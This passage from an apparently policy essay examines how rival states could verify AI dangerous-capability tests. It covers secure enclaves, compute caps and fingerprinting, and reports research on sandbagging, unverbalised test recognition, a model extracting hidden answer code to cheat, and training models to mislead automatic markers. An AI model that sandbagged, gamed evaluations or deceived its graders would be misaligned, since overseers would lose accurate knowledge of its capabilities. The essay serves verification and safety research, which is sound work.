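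The difficulty depends on the weapon. For chemical weapons, at least 20 countries have a designated laboratory that is not under suspension, although identifying a nerve agent is a different skill from judging how much a model helps someone make one. No international agency does similar work for biological weapons. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping others make them. Giving a neutral country detailed questions and answers on nuclear weapons design could breach the treaty. To test models on this subject, C might have to let experts from A and B write the questions, which would bring back many of the problems of joint custody.

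C's store of questions would also be an obvious target for spies and terrorists, because it might contain the best questions from several states, while a national suite contains what one state's experts know. Split keys would make theft harder, but the people who write and review the questions would still have to read them.

C could divide the items among several sites, but this helps less than it seems to. Suppose each site has a 2% chance of a serious leak each year. With all 1,000 items in one place, the chance of losing them is 2%. With 200 items at each of five sites, the chance of at least one leak is

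1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

The expected loss is the same in both cases, 20 items a year, but the five sites suffer smaller leaks more often. This is better if the danger grows with the number of items leaked, but worse if a terrorist group could learn nearly as much from 200 items as from 1,000. C would do better to hold as few of the most hazardous items as possible and use harmless substitutes wherever its experts can justify them.

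### Which body could Washington and Beijing accept?

No existing evaluator would be easy for both sides to accept. AISI belongs to a close American ally. Hurel and colleagues report that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had the task since 2025 of looking for weaknesses and covert behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. China would be unlikely to give it a model. Most well-known private evaluators work in Britain or the United States, and a Chinese state institute would be just as unacceptable to Washington.

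A United Nations agency would suit China better than it would suit the United States. China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025 and suggested basing it in Shanghai. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The current talks between the two countries fall short of such control, and neither government has publicly offered to let an outside agency test its models.

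Singapore is a more plausible host. It works closely with both countries, it led half of the network's third exercise, and it has an OPCW-designated laboratory. Switzerland also has a designated laboratory and a long tradition of neutrality. Either could provide a building and a respected head for the examining body. On its own, though, either would find it much harder to supply enough weapons experts or to resist heavy pressure from Washington or Beijing.

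The OPCW's handling of samples suggests a way to rely less on the host. China and the United States have both accepted a system in which each other's laboratories may analyse samples, because the OPCW grades the laboratories, removes the labels from the samples and has a second laboratory analyse them too. An AI agency could likewise use examiners from both countries and from neutral ones, and keep only a small staff of its own. Of the four arrangements in the table, this combination of an agency and a mixed team seems most likely to be accepted, although both governments would have to allow far more access than they do today.

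The United States and China could try the least sensitive part of the testing without signing a halt agreement. Singapore, for instance, could send the same small model with a hidden skill in recipe arithmetic to an American team, a Chinese team and a few others, and publish each team's grade. Neither country would have to reveal a weapons question or a leading model, and each would learn whether the other's examiners can find a deliberately hidden ability.

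## The case against making tests the trigger

Suppose A and B solve every problem of custody. Nobody outside C sees the 1,000 questions, A's weights stay safe, and both states agree that the questions are good. C tests A's model and reports a score of 540, below the trigger of 600. Critics of test-based agreements, who like Scher and Thiergart consider secrecy the easier half of the problem, would still not accept that score as a reason to let A continue training.

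### What a pass proves and a fail does not

A model passes a weapons test when it can do the dangerous tasks, so a pass is the bad result. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* why a pass is much stronger evidence than a fail. Examiners who see a model do a task know that it can do that task, but if it fails, they have learned only that this test, with this elicitation, did not bring out the ability, which the model may still have.

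Their clearest example comes from computer security. On one type of task in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded 5% of the time. In Project Naptime, security researchers at Google then gave the same model better scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The score rose to 71% with one attempt per task and to 100% with several. A trigger set at 60% would have stopped the model only with the better scaffolding.

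A pass has limits too, as the WMDP scores suggested, but the weakness of a fail matters more because a fail would let A continue.

Examiners who worry about misuse by outsiders only need to find what a plausible attacker would find, not the limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be feasible when the attackers are amateurs. But B also worries about A's government, which has the weights, the developers and plenty of time. The examiners may be less able than a state to find what the model can do, and they can't easily learn what a state can do because that information is classified.

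### When the tested party wants a low score

Companies that want a good benchmark score tell examiners how to get the best performance from their models. A's developers also know their model best, but they gain nothing by explaining which prompts or tools would raise its score.

Secrecy removes the usual way of correcting a low result, which is for other people to try the model. Project Naptime could correct the first result for GPT-4 Turbo because a second team had access to both the tasks and the model. Harack and colleagues add that people usually keep discovering what a model can do for months after its release, as users try it on new problems. If only C holds the test items and A's model is secret, no second team can repeat the test with more effort, and no public users can discover what it missed.

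B could demand proof that the examiners had tried hard enough. Scher and Thiergart list such a proof among their verification methods but warn that it may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI systems. To provide it, C would have to show that no other prompt, tool or modest amount of extra training would get better results from the model. Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to do that even for current models.

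Examiners can uncover some of a model's hidden skills by training it further on correct answers. This method fails when the model surpasses human experts, because nobody can write examples of a skill that no person has.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can lower its own score only if it has some indication that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. They showed the models 746 records of conversations and coding work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured performance.

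Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider on its own whether it is being tested.

UK AISI's results for two Claude models, which Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, compare the two situations:

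| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

An examiner who only read what the models wrote during the test would have concluded that the newer one noticed tests less often.

Donnelly and colleagues then investigated whether examiners could use a model's internal activity to detect when it recognizes a test without saying so. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print the sign § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention testing in its written reasoning. They used the sign to check three families of detection methods, none of which was given the sign's meaning. None of the methods reliably predicted when the sign would appear.

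The model seems to have recognised many tests by the format of their questions. Without extra instructions, it printed the sign in 90.8% of its answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, but in only 7.7% of ordinary conversations. It never printed the sign on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. A weapons test made up of 1,000 exam questions would probably be easy to recognise.

It is less clear whether recognizing a test changes a model's answers. Donnelly and colleagues cite several studies in which models behaved more safely when they noticed a test, and another in which noticing had at most a small effect on open models' answers. Much of this research examines how models behave rather than how much they can do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), for instance, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of the transcripts from an alignment evaluation.

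There is therefore fairly little evidence that models lower their ability scores on their own. B's more immediate worry is A's developers, because the experiment with the § sign shows that a developer can train a model to react to tests without saying that it has noticed them.

### Searching for a hidden ability

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI had one team hide models' abilities and another look for them. The first team prepared five models. Two had password locks that lowered their scores on certain tests, and three had no hidden abilities but did have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

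The second team put 160 hours of work into reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly judging all three honest ones to be sandbagging. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it got two right, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

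The researchers did restore a locked model's full performance by training it on a single correct answer to a question from the test. The same training sometimes raised the score of a model that had not been locked, so a rise did not prove that anyone had cheated.

This drawback matters less for a trigger, because B needs to know what A's model can do, whether or not A was honest. If one example lifts the score from 540 to 650, A can supply that example as easily as C can, so 650 is the better estimate of the model's ability. But A would have to let C alter a copy of its model. The example would also have to come from the dangerous subject itself, because training on other kinds of task did not remove the sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that password locks may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model develops on its own, and both of their locked models came from the same Llama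 model.

Other methods act directly on the model's internals. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes adjusting a model's internal activity while it answers. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered about as much hidden ability as training did. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes switching off selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between words. This recovered suppressed ability and left honest performance almost unchanged. Both methods require the deepest level of access, which A is least willing to give. The researchers in the first study also knew that the models were locked, whereas C would not.

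C could look for suspicious patterns in the answers instead. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method psychologists use to check whether patients are faking memory loss. On questions with four options, guessing gives 25% on average, and a patient who scores well below that must know the right answers in order to avoid them. On 1,000 such questions, a pure guesser would score below about 223 only 2.5% of the time. But when the small models in this experiment were told to do badly, they came to favour certain answer positions rather than avoid the right answers. The check would also miss a model that aimed for 540 out of 1,000, which is far above chance.

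### GPT-5.6 Sol and a trigger at 16 hours

Models can also cheat to inflate their scores. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules for such attempts. Suppose A and B had agreed to stop training at 16 hours, or two working days:

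| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% range | Would training stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably | Yes |

A would argue that copying an answer should count as a failure, because the model has not done the work. B could reply that finding the hidden answer takes skill, and that the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Leaving these attempts out avoids that argument, but when METR did so, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

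The states could choose a rule before the test, but they would still have to agree on which attempts counted as cheating. Both sides would want to read the task and the record of what the model did to settle that, but neither could if the test were secret. A rule also wouldn't remove ordinary sampling error, since the first two ranges both include 16 hours.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI treats Sol as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but says it does not reach that level in AI self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

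This is a sensible way to decide when everyone involved accepts some judgement. OpenAI's lawyers and press staff also had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. B would hardly accept an assessment of A's model that depended on A's figures and needed A's approval.

### Triggers that need no dangerous questions

Some critics would leave weapons questions out of the trigger and limit the computing power that goes into training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of this kind at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* measures training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations:

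- The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would be free.

B could check the limit by arithmetic. Suppose each of A's chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on average. A thousand of them would reach the limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. B needs to know how many chips A has, how fast they are and what they were doing, but nobody has to write a question about weapons. The draft also bans groups of more than 16 leading chips outside monitored buildings. At the same speed, 16 chips would need about five years.

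Harack and colleagues suggest capping model size as a way around password locks. States would set the cap somewhat below the size of the smallest model that could pose a serious threat. The cap would apply regardless of any hidden capabilities.

A third option is to ban the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for this in late 2025. Such an agreement would not need a test result to stop training, because training would already have stopped. But states would need some evidence to justify restarting, and a low score on a dangerous-capability test would still be weak evidence.

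These plans still require some dangerous questions, because someone has to estimate where danger begins. Each state could do this with its own secret test and bring only a proposed limit to the negotiations. That is much easier than getting one state to accept its rival's test as the reason to stop a particular run.

The advantage also depends on acting early. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the same draft treaty, considers the case where a catastrophically dangerous model already exists. States would then also have to monitor how people used models, perhaps by detecting work on biological weapons. A detector for such work would need some of the knowledge that the states were trying to protect.

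### What the limits would miss

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and that better algorithms and data keep raising what a model can do with the same amount of computation. If improvements halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP today would fit under their limit in three years. They propose restricting research into better algorithms too, and checking this partly through interviews and whistleblowers, but inspectors would find research harder to monitor than chips.

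A size cap has similar gaps. Harack and colleagues point out that a developer may be able to join several smaller models into a larger system, or use one model to produce training data that makes another more capable.

Hidden chips are a further problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposed agreements and found strict limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. They expect that states can still monitor declared chips and track new ones if the limit falls, since very few companies can make advanced chips. As the limit falls, finding existing chips that a state has hidden becomes unworkable first. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 leading chips, but the 1,000 chips in the calculation above would need only about 1 megawatt.

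Gaps in chip records leave a lot of room for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining chips, hundreds of thousands and possibly millions have no known owner.

The limits would also stop much harmless work. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and imposing costs on industry. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would forbid new runs of that size. Unless the states agreed on exceptions, a translation model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, while a 10²¹ FLOP model trained on hazardous biology would need no approval. That may be acceptable in a treaty against superintelligence, but it suits an agreement about weapons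 knowledge less well, because a small specialised model might be dangerous.

### Tests with a margin and other evidence

The best reason to keep tests is that they can tell these two models apart. Barnett and Thiergart also want to keep tests, but they think precautions should not be based on tests alone, and that states and companies should set their red lines much lower than they would if the tests were reliable.

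Suppose experts believe that danger begins at a true score of 600, and that examiners who try hard still miss up to 100 points. The states could then stop training at a measured score of 500, which A's 540 would exceed. This margin protects B against ordinary mistakes in elicitation, but it would not have been enough for GPT-4 Turbo, whose score rose by 66 percentage points with better scaffolding. A margin also does little against deliberate sandbagging, because A could aim for 440 as easily as for 540.

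The states could deal with part of this by stopping training after a high score but not letting A continue on the basis of a low score alone. B would also look at A's computing records, interview its staff and protect whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart believe states could introduce interviews and whistleblower programmes within a year. They also expect a powerful model in wide use to leave visible traces in the economy, although its use for cyber operations or further AI research might stay hidden.

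Together, these sources can expose an implausibly low score. If A used twenty times as much computing power as B but its model scored 540 to B's 700, B would have good reason to ask for an explanation. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors with enough time and access might train models with A's algorithm on other data and measure how ability grows with size. If A's model fell far below that trend, its test score might understate its ability.

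This arrangement is hard on A, which might have to stop an expensive run even though nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. A would probably accept it only if B's models faced the same rule. Barnett and Thiergart expect that once a test has halted training, people will face strong pressure to find a quick fix or to argue that the science is too young to justify the halt. A and B should therefore decide before the first test what would allow training to restart. A lower score on a second test should not be enough, since A might have hidden the dangerous ability better instead of removing it.

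## Can a test be run while both test and model stay hidden?

Both the joint test suite and the outside examiner C depend on a machine that can put questions to A's model without showing A the questions or showing anyone else the model. Without it, C would have to store A's weights, and every test would use up its questions by exposing them, so A and B could not keep reusing their 1,000 items. States that agree with the critics and treat a test as only one piece of evidence would still need the machine for the tests they still use.

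### Why both sides need privacy

In their paper on mutual privacy, Bucknall and colleagues argue that outsiders can't test closed models properly unless the arrangement protects the examiner's secrets as well as the developer's. Most of the proposals they reviewed protected only the developer's. In one, the developer reads and approves all of the examiner's code. Two others use zero-knowledge proofs to keep the model secret but let the developer watch the whole audit.

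An examiner may have to hide its methods as well as its questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in some cars recognised the official test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The emission controls worked less well outside the test. They suspect that Volkswagen could not have tailored the software so precisely if it had known less about the procedure. An AI developer that runs the test on its own computers could cheat more easily, because it usually knows when a test is taking place.

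Some arguments favor letting the developer watch. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. That is a good reason for openness between partners, but A wants the examiners to find less. Bucknall and colleagues also take seriously the public's interest in judging a test's quality. They suggest that an official body could accredit examiners and that secrecy could be greatest where national security is at stake.

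They identified three possible solutions: a neutral intermediary who sees everything, cryptography, and protected hardware. Engineers have since tried protected hardware on a commercial model.

### A double-blind evaluation, step by step

A double-blind evaluation hides the test items from the developer and the model's weights from the examiner. Trask and colleagues describe a system that uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that the machine's operator should be unable to read it. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

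If A and B used this system, a test would go roughly as follows:

1. The states agree on the test, and one of them starts the enclave, perhaps on a rented machine. If their programs have to fit together, each state first gives the other a mock version, such as a fake model that accepts questions in the right format.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs a report of all these codes, which engineers call an attestation.
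3. Both states check the report. The signature has to lead back to the chip maker, and the codes have to match the software that the states expect. The report also has to include a random number that the checking state has just sent, so that nobody can present an old report.
4. Each state submits the program it wants to run, reads the other's and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
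5. A's weights and B's items enter in encrypted form. The states encrypt them for a key that the enclave created when it started and included in its signed report.
6. The enclave puts the questions to the model and releases only the agreed result. It then shuts down and destroys the temporary key that protected its memory.

The signed report proves that the enclave is running some fixed set of programs, but B cannot tell from a hash what those programs do. B therefore needs source code it can read and a way to check that the code matches the hash. Normally, two people who turn the same source code into a working program can get slightly different files, and so different hashes. A reproducible build gives everyone exactly the same file, so B can build the program itself, or ask someone it trusts to do so, and compare the hashes. A single honest person who gets a different result can expose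 a substituted program.

The lowest layers of software are an exception, because chip makers keep them secret. Trask and colleagues accept this secrecy partly because the states already rely on the maker's signature, and partly because every customer receives the same software, so an operator cannot use it to target one victim.

Approving the code is hard when the code itself contains secrets. Trask and colleagues explain the basic method with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both can read the short program that compares the two numbers, because it contains no secrets. But A's code for running its model does contain secrets, and B's code for marking the answers may too.

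The proposed solution is to let each side black out part of its code. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden part calls only functions on an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none that could send data out of the enclave. B can therefore be fairly confident that A's hidden code will not copy the questions. But ordinary arithmetic is enough to spoil an answer, so the check does not show that the hidden code runs the model at full strength, and A could still sandbag.

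### The trials

OpenMined, the nonprofit whose PySyft software manages the approvals, has taken part in three trials. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute. In 2026 Google let the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI safety institute test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI used questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons.

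| | 2024 pilot | AVERI and MLCommons | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, standing in for Anthropic's own models | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Test material | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset | Prompts from the AILuminate benchmark that no model had processed before | Private prompts meant to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context |
| Hardware | NVIDIA H100 and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud | NVIDIA H100 and an Intel processor in Google's cloud | Enclave in Google's cloud |
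| Who saw the outputs | The researcher who started the test | AVERI's staff, who graded them | Google could not see them |

The pilot tested cooperation more than security. With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing. That is quick for one fixed test, but elicitation means trying one approach after another, and 100 separately approved attempts at the same pace would take about 47 hours of joint calls. Scher and Thiergart suggest that states might jointly build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both trust to experiment with a model and retrain it. Both states would then have to examine the bot as carefully as any other part of the system.

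The 2026 trials are much better evidence, because both sides had something to protect. The AILuminate prompts covered chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber hazards, among others. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the examiners could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts or the responses. But the published accounts come from the organisations that took part, and no independent team has reported trying to break the system. Trask and colleagues also reported no scores, so we learn about the testing system but very little about the model.

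They are open about three gaps:

- Google's engineers could not run the model using only open-source components without a great deal more work. Some proprietary code stayed in, and AVERI could neither inspect it nor check it against an approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the process for building it. Nobody else can reproduce an individual build, however, because the process needs Google's private signing keys.
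- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Google thus supplied the model, some of the uninspected code, the computer and the service used to verify the software. This may be acceptable when the developer has agreed to a friendly test and has a reputation to lose. If A supplied all four, B would be relying on A for most of the assurance that A was not cheating.

The trials were also small. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues name larger clusters of enclaves as their next step, but in the report on the 2024 pilot they warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could reveal information about the model.

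### What the protection costs

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge measured the cost of a similar system in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in an enclave in Amazon's cloud. The enclave ran on ordinary processors without a graphics chip, so they compressed the model to fit. They compared it with the same compressed model outside an enclave and with an uncompressed version on a graphics chip. Prices and speeds are per token, the word or piece of a word that a model handles at one time.

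| | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, in an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics chip, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

If a model wrote 1,000 tokens in answer to each of 200 items, the enclave would take about 30 hours and cost $11.60. The graphics chip would take about 17 minutes and cost 24 cents. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive, but the protection itself caused little of the delay. It slowed the ordinary processor by about 10% and roughly doubled the price, because the researchers had to rent a larger machine. Most of the difference came from doing without a graphics chip. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a graphics chip matches the ordinary processor without an enclave.)

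Schnabl and colleagues expect a finished system on suitable graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected testing. Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure of less than 5% extra computing time for the H100. Either overhead would be trivial next to the cost of training a large model.

The loss of accuracy is more worrying when the score triggers a halt. The model in the enclave scored 7.5 percentage points below the uncompressed one, partly because of the compression. With the same loss on the weapons test, a model able to answer 630 of the 1,000 items would score 555 and avoid the halt. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement linking the two versions. This prevents A from substituting a different model, but it doesn't restore the lost accuracy.

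The US government is also interested in the method. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous testing of AI systems when the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential, including for national security. The work is meant to inform voluntary standards, and NIST's example of something to measure is AI's effect on workers' productivity. The announcement contains no results, and a test of workplace software is very different from a test that a rival state has to accept.

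### When the chip maker may belong to the other side

Trask and colleagues' guarantee depends on the chip's maker and the computer's operator not working together against the user. If they did, the maker could certify a false key, and the operator could then pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave and read everything sent to it.

AVERI could reasonably assume that Intel, NVIDIA and Google would not conspire over a benchmark. China would have much more reason to worry about putting its best model into the same machine. All the chips in the three trials came from American companies and ran in American clouds, and China may doubt that those companies could refuse a demand from the US government. The United States would have the same doubts about Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre.

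Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties could run a test on enclaves from several makers and decide later which result to trust. For A and B, this would make a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. Suppose an American and a Chinese enclave each independently have a 5% chance of a secret flaw. The chance that both are flawed, leaving no sound machine to expose a false score, is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. The chance that at least one can leak the model and the questions is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%.

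The machine's location also matters, because if the enclave is in A's building, A's engineers can open it, measure it and interfere with it for as long as they like. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that NVIDIA had not designed its protection to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that AI chips had not had the years of hostile testing that would justify confidence in them. Newer chips may be better, but researchers have kept finding attacks on enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite examples from 2021, 2024 and 2025. If A extracted the signing key from even one genuine chip, A could sign a report for an enclave that did not exist.

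### A guarded building on neutral ground

One response is to rely less on the chip and more on the building around it. Harack and colleagues propose doing this with a neutral data centre that the states would build, inspect and guard together. During training, A's own data centre would produce cryptographic commitments to the model and its code. A would later send the model and code themselves, encrypted, to the neutral site, where a machine would check them against the commitments. B would send its secret test to the same machine, and only the result would come out.

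Each side could inspect the equipment before use and watch it afterwards with cameras, microphones and other sensors, so neither could attack the chips in private. A hidden flaw in a chip would also be less useful, because even if the chip secretly copied the questions, the copy would still have to leave the building.

The proposal has two weaknesses. First, A has to send its weights abroad, and although they travel encrypted, the neutral site must be able to decrypt them. Second, inspectors can't check everything inside a modern AI chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues say that few institutions, if any, can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states, and that a realistic plan for such a data centre still needs to be researched.

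### Machines that check each other

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a design that would keep A's data at home and would not need a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and offers the design as a working draft for others to criticise. Devices on the network cables of A's data centre first hash all the traffic and send B only the hashes. B later picks some hashes at random, and A has to feed the original data behind them into a sealed room on its own premises.

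The room contains at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. All receive the same data and do the same calculation, and a result leaves the room only if their results match. Optical splitters, which are little more than glass fibres fused together, give A a copy of everything that B's computers send out. A can compare this copy with its own result to check that nothing extra has left. B can rely on the result because its own computers helped produce it.

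A light signal could still carry a hidden message in its timing or colour. In the design, A's equipment therefore converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back into light, with the timing changed. Another splitter returns a copy to B, so B can check that A altered nothing else. Both sides can inspect the splitters under a microscope, which is much easier than inspecting a processor.

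The computers have to agree exactly, but different chips round numbers differently. Over a long calculation, a tiny rounding difference can change a word in the model's output and then its answer. If the trigger is 120 correct answers out of 200, one machine might count 120 and another 119. Cankaya thinks A can prevent this by recording the hardware, the software versions and the number of requests the chips processed together, so that other machines can repeat the same arithmetic in the same order.

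For a weapons test, the larger problem is that the design is meant mainly to protect A. Every group of computers gets the same input, so B's questions would also be readable on a machine A supplied, in a building A owns. The room would have to prevent leaks to A as strictly as leaks to B. For A's ordinary servers, Cankaya considers it realistic to keep secret signals below a few thousand bits per second, which would make hidden use of the chips harder. A test needs far better protection, because at 1,000 bits per second, a suite of 1,000 items of 500 characters each (about 4 million bits) would leak in a little over an hour.

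Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10% of what the hardware it monitors costs, and ideally less than 1%. These figures are targets and haven't been measured.

### Proofs without a shared machine

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a shared machine. A would commit to its weights, run the model itself, and send B each answer with a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. B could check the proof without learning the weights, regardless of who made A's chips.

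Such proofs take a lot of computing. Cankaya gives figures for two systems published in 2024, and newer ones may be faster:

- ZKML needed about an hour on 128 processor cores, with a terabyte of memory, for a model with 81 million weights.
- zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 2,048 tokens.

A test needs far fewer proofs than monitoring a whole data centre. If each question and its answer fit into 2,048 tokens, zkLLM could check 200 finished answers at 803 seconds each, or about 45 hours in total on one chip. Cankaya reports that the time grows roughly with the square root of the model's size. If this held for a model 100 times larger, which is a bold assumption, the same job would take about 19 days on one chip, or four and a half hours on 100 chips. Models that reason at length write far more than 2,048 tokens, so the proofs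 could need much more chip time. Even so, a state that can afford to train a leading model could probably afford the proofs.

Standard systems of this kind reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, though researchers have hidden most of it for some simpler image models. These systems also calculate with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the model's answers may differ slightly from those it gives in normal use.

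A more basic objection is that A has to run the model, and therefore has to read the questions. Zero-knowledge proofs of this type protect A's model but not B's test, so they would suit questions that the states are about to retire. For questions they want to use again, the neutral data centre is the most promising of the three designs because it is meant to hide the model and the test from both states, though it is also the only one that requires A to send its model abroad.

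### Was it the right model?

If a sealed machine reports that a model got 540 items right, B still has to know which model it tested. The machine can compute a hash, or fingerprint, of the weights and the code that runs them, and sign it together with the score. When A later deploys a model, another machine that B trusts computes the fingerprint again. If A has changed even one weight, the fingerprints won't match.

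In Schnabl and colleagues' system, an enclave also runs the model for its users. It looks up the published test record, compares the model's fingerprint with the one recorded there, and won't start if they differ. It can then attach to each answer signed evidence that the tested model produced it. A and B could require the same in their data centres.

A harmless correction to a model changes its fingerprint as completely as another month of training on weapons data would. This is a problem because developers often modify a model between the outside test and its release. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secure record of all changes, which might show that one model came from another through only small alterations. The weights also change constantly during training, so a fingerprint taken one day will not match the model the next. Inspectors could repeat part of the training to confirm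 that one saved version led to the next.

The fingerprint should also cover the tools around the model. A fingerprint of the weights alone would not have captured the better scaffolding that sharply raised GPT-4 Turbo's score.

Fingerprinting cannot reveal an undeclared model, because it compares two models that B already knows about. If A trains another model at a secret site, its fingerprint never enters the records, and every check on the declared model still succeeds. Harack and colleagues describe the same problem for any digital system that a state opens to inspection, since the state may keep a second system elsewhere. To find models outside the buildings that inspectors have searched, B still has to rely on chip records and intelligence.

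### Who marks a hazardous answer?

If the questions have short, fixed answers, a program inside the sealed machine can mark the model's responses, so nobody has to read anything. But practical problems often have several acceptable solutions, so someone or something has to judge the responses.

In the AVERI trial, the answers left the enclave encrypted, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them. This worked because Google was willing to let AVERI read its model's answers. If B's staff graded A's answers to 200 weapons questions in the same way, they would learn in detail about A's model and might also gain weapons knowledge that B lacked.

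A and B could have a second AI model mark the answers inside the machine. It would need clear rules and very little freedom in what it reported. Cankaya describes Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files but can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Automatic markers are often too lenient, though, as the network of AI institutes found in its joint tests. If a model answers 55% of the items correctly and the marker accepts one in eight of its wrong answers, the reported score would be 55 + 45 ÷ 8, or about 61%, and A would have to halt. A could also train its model to add text that misleads the marker into rejecting correct answers.

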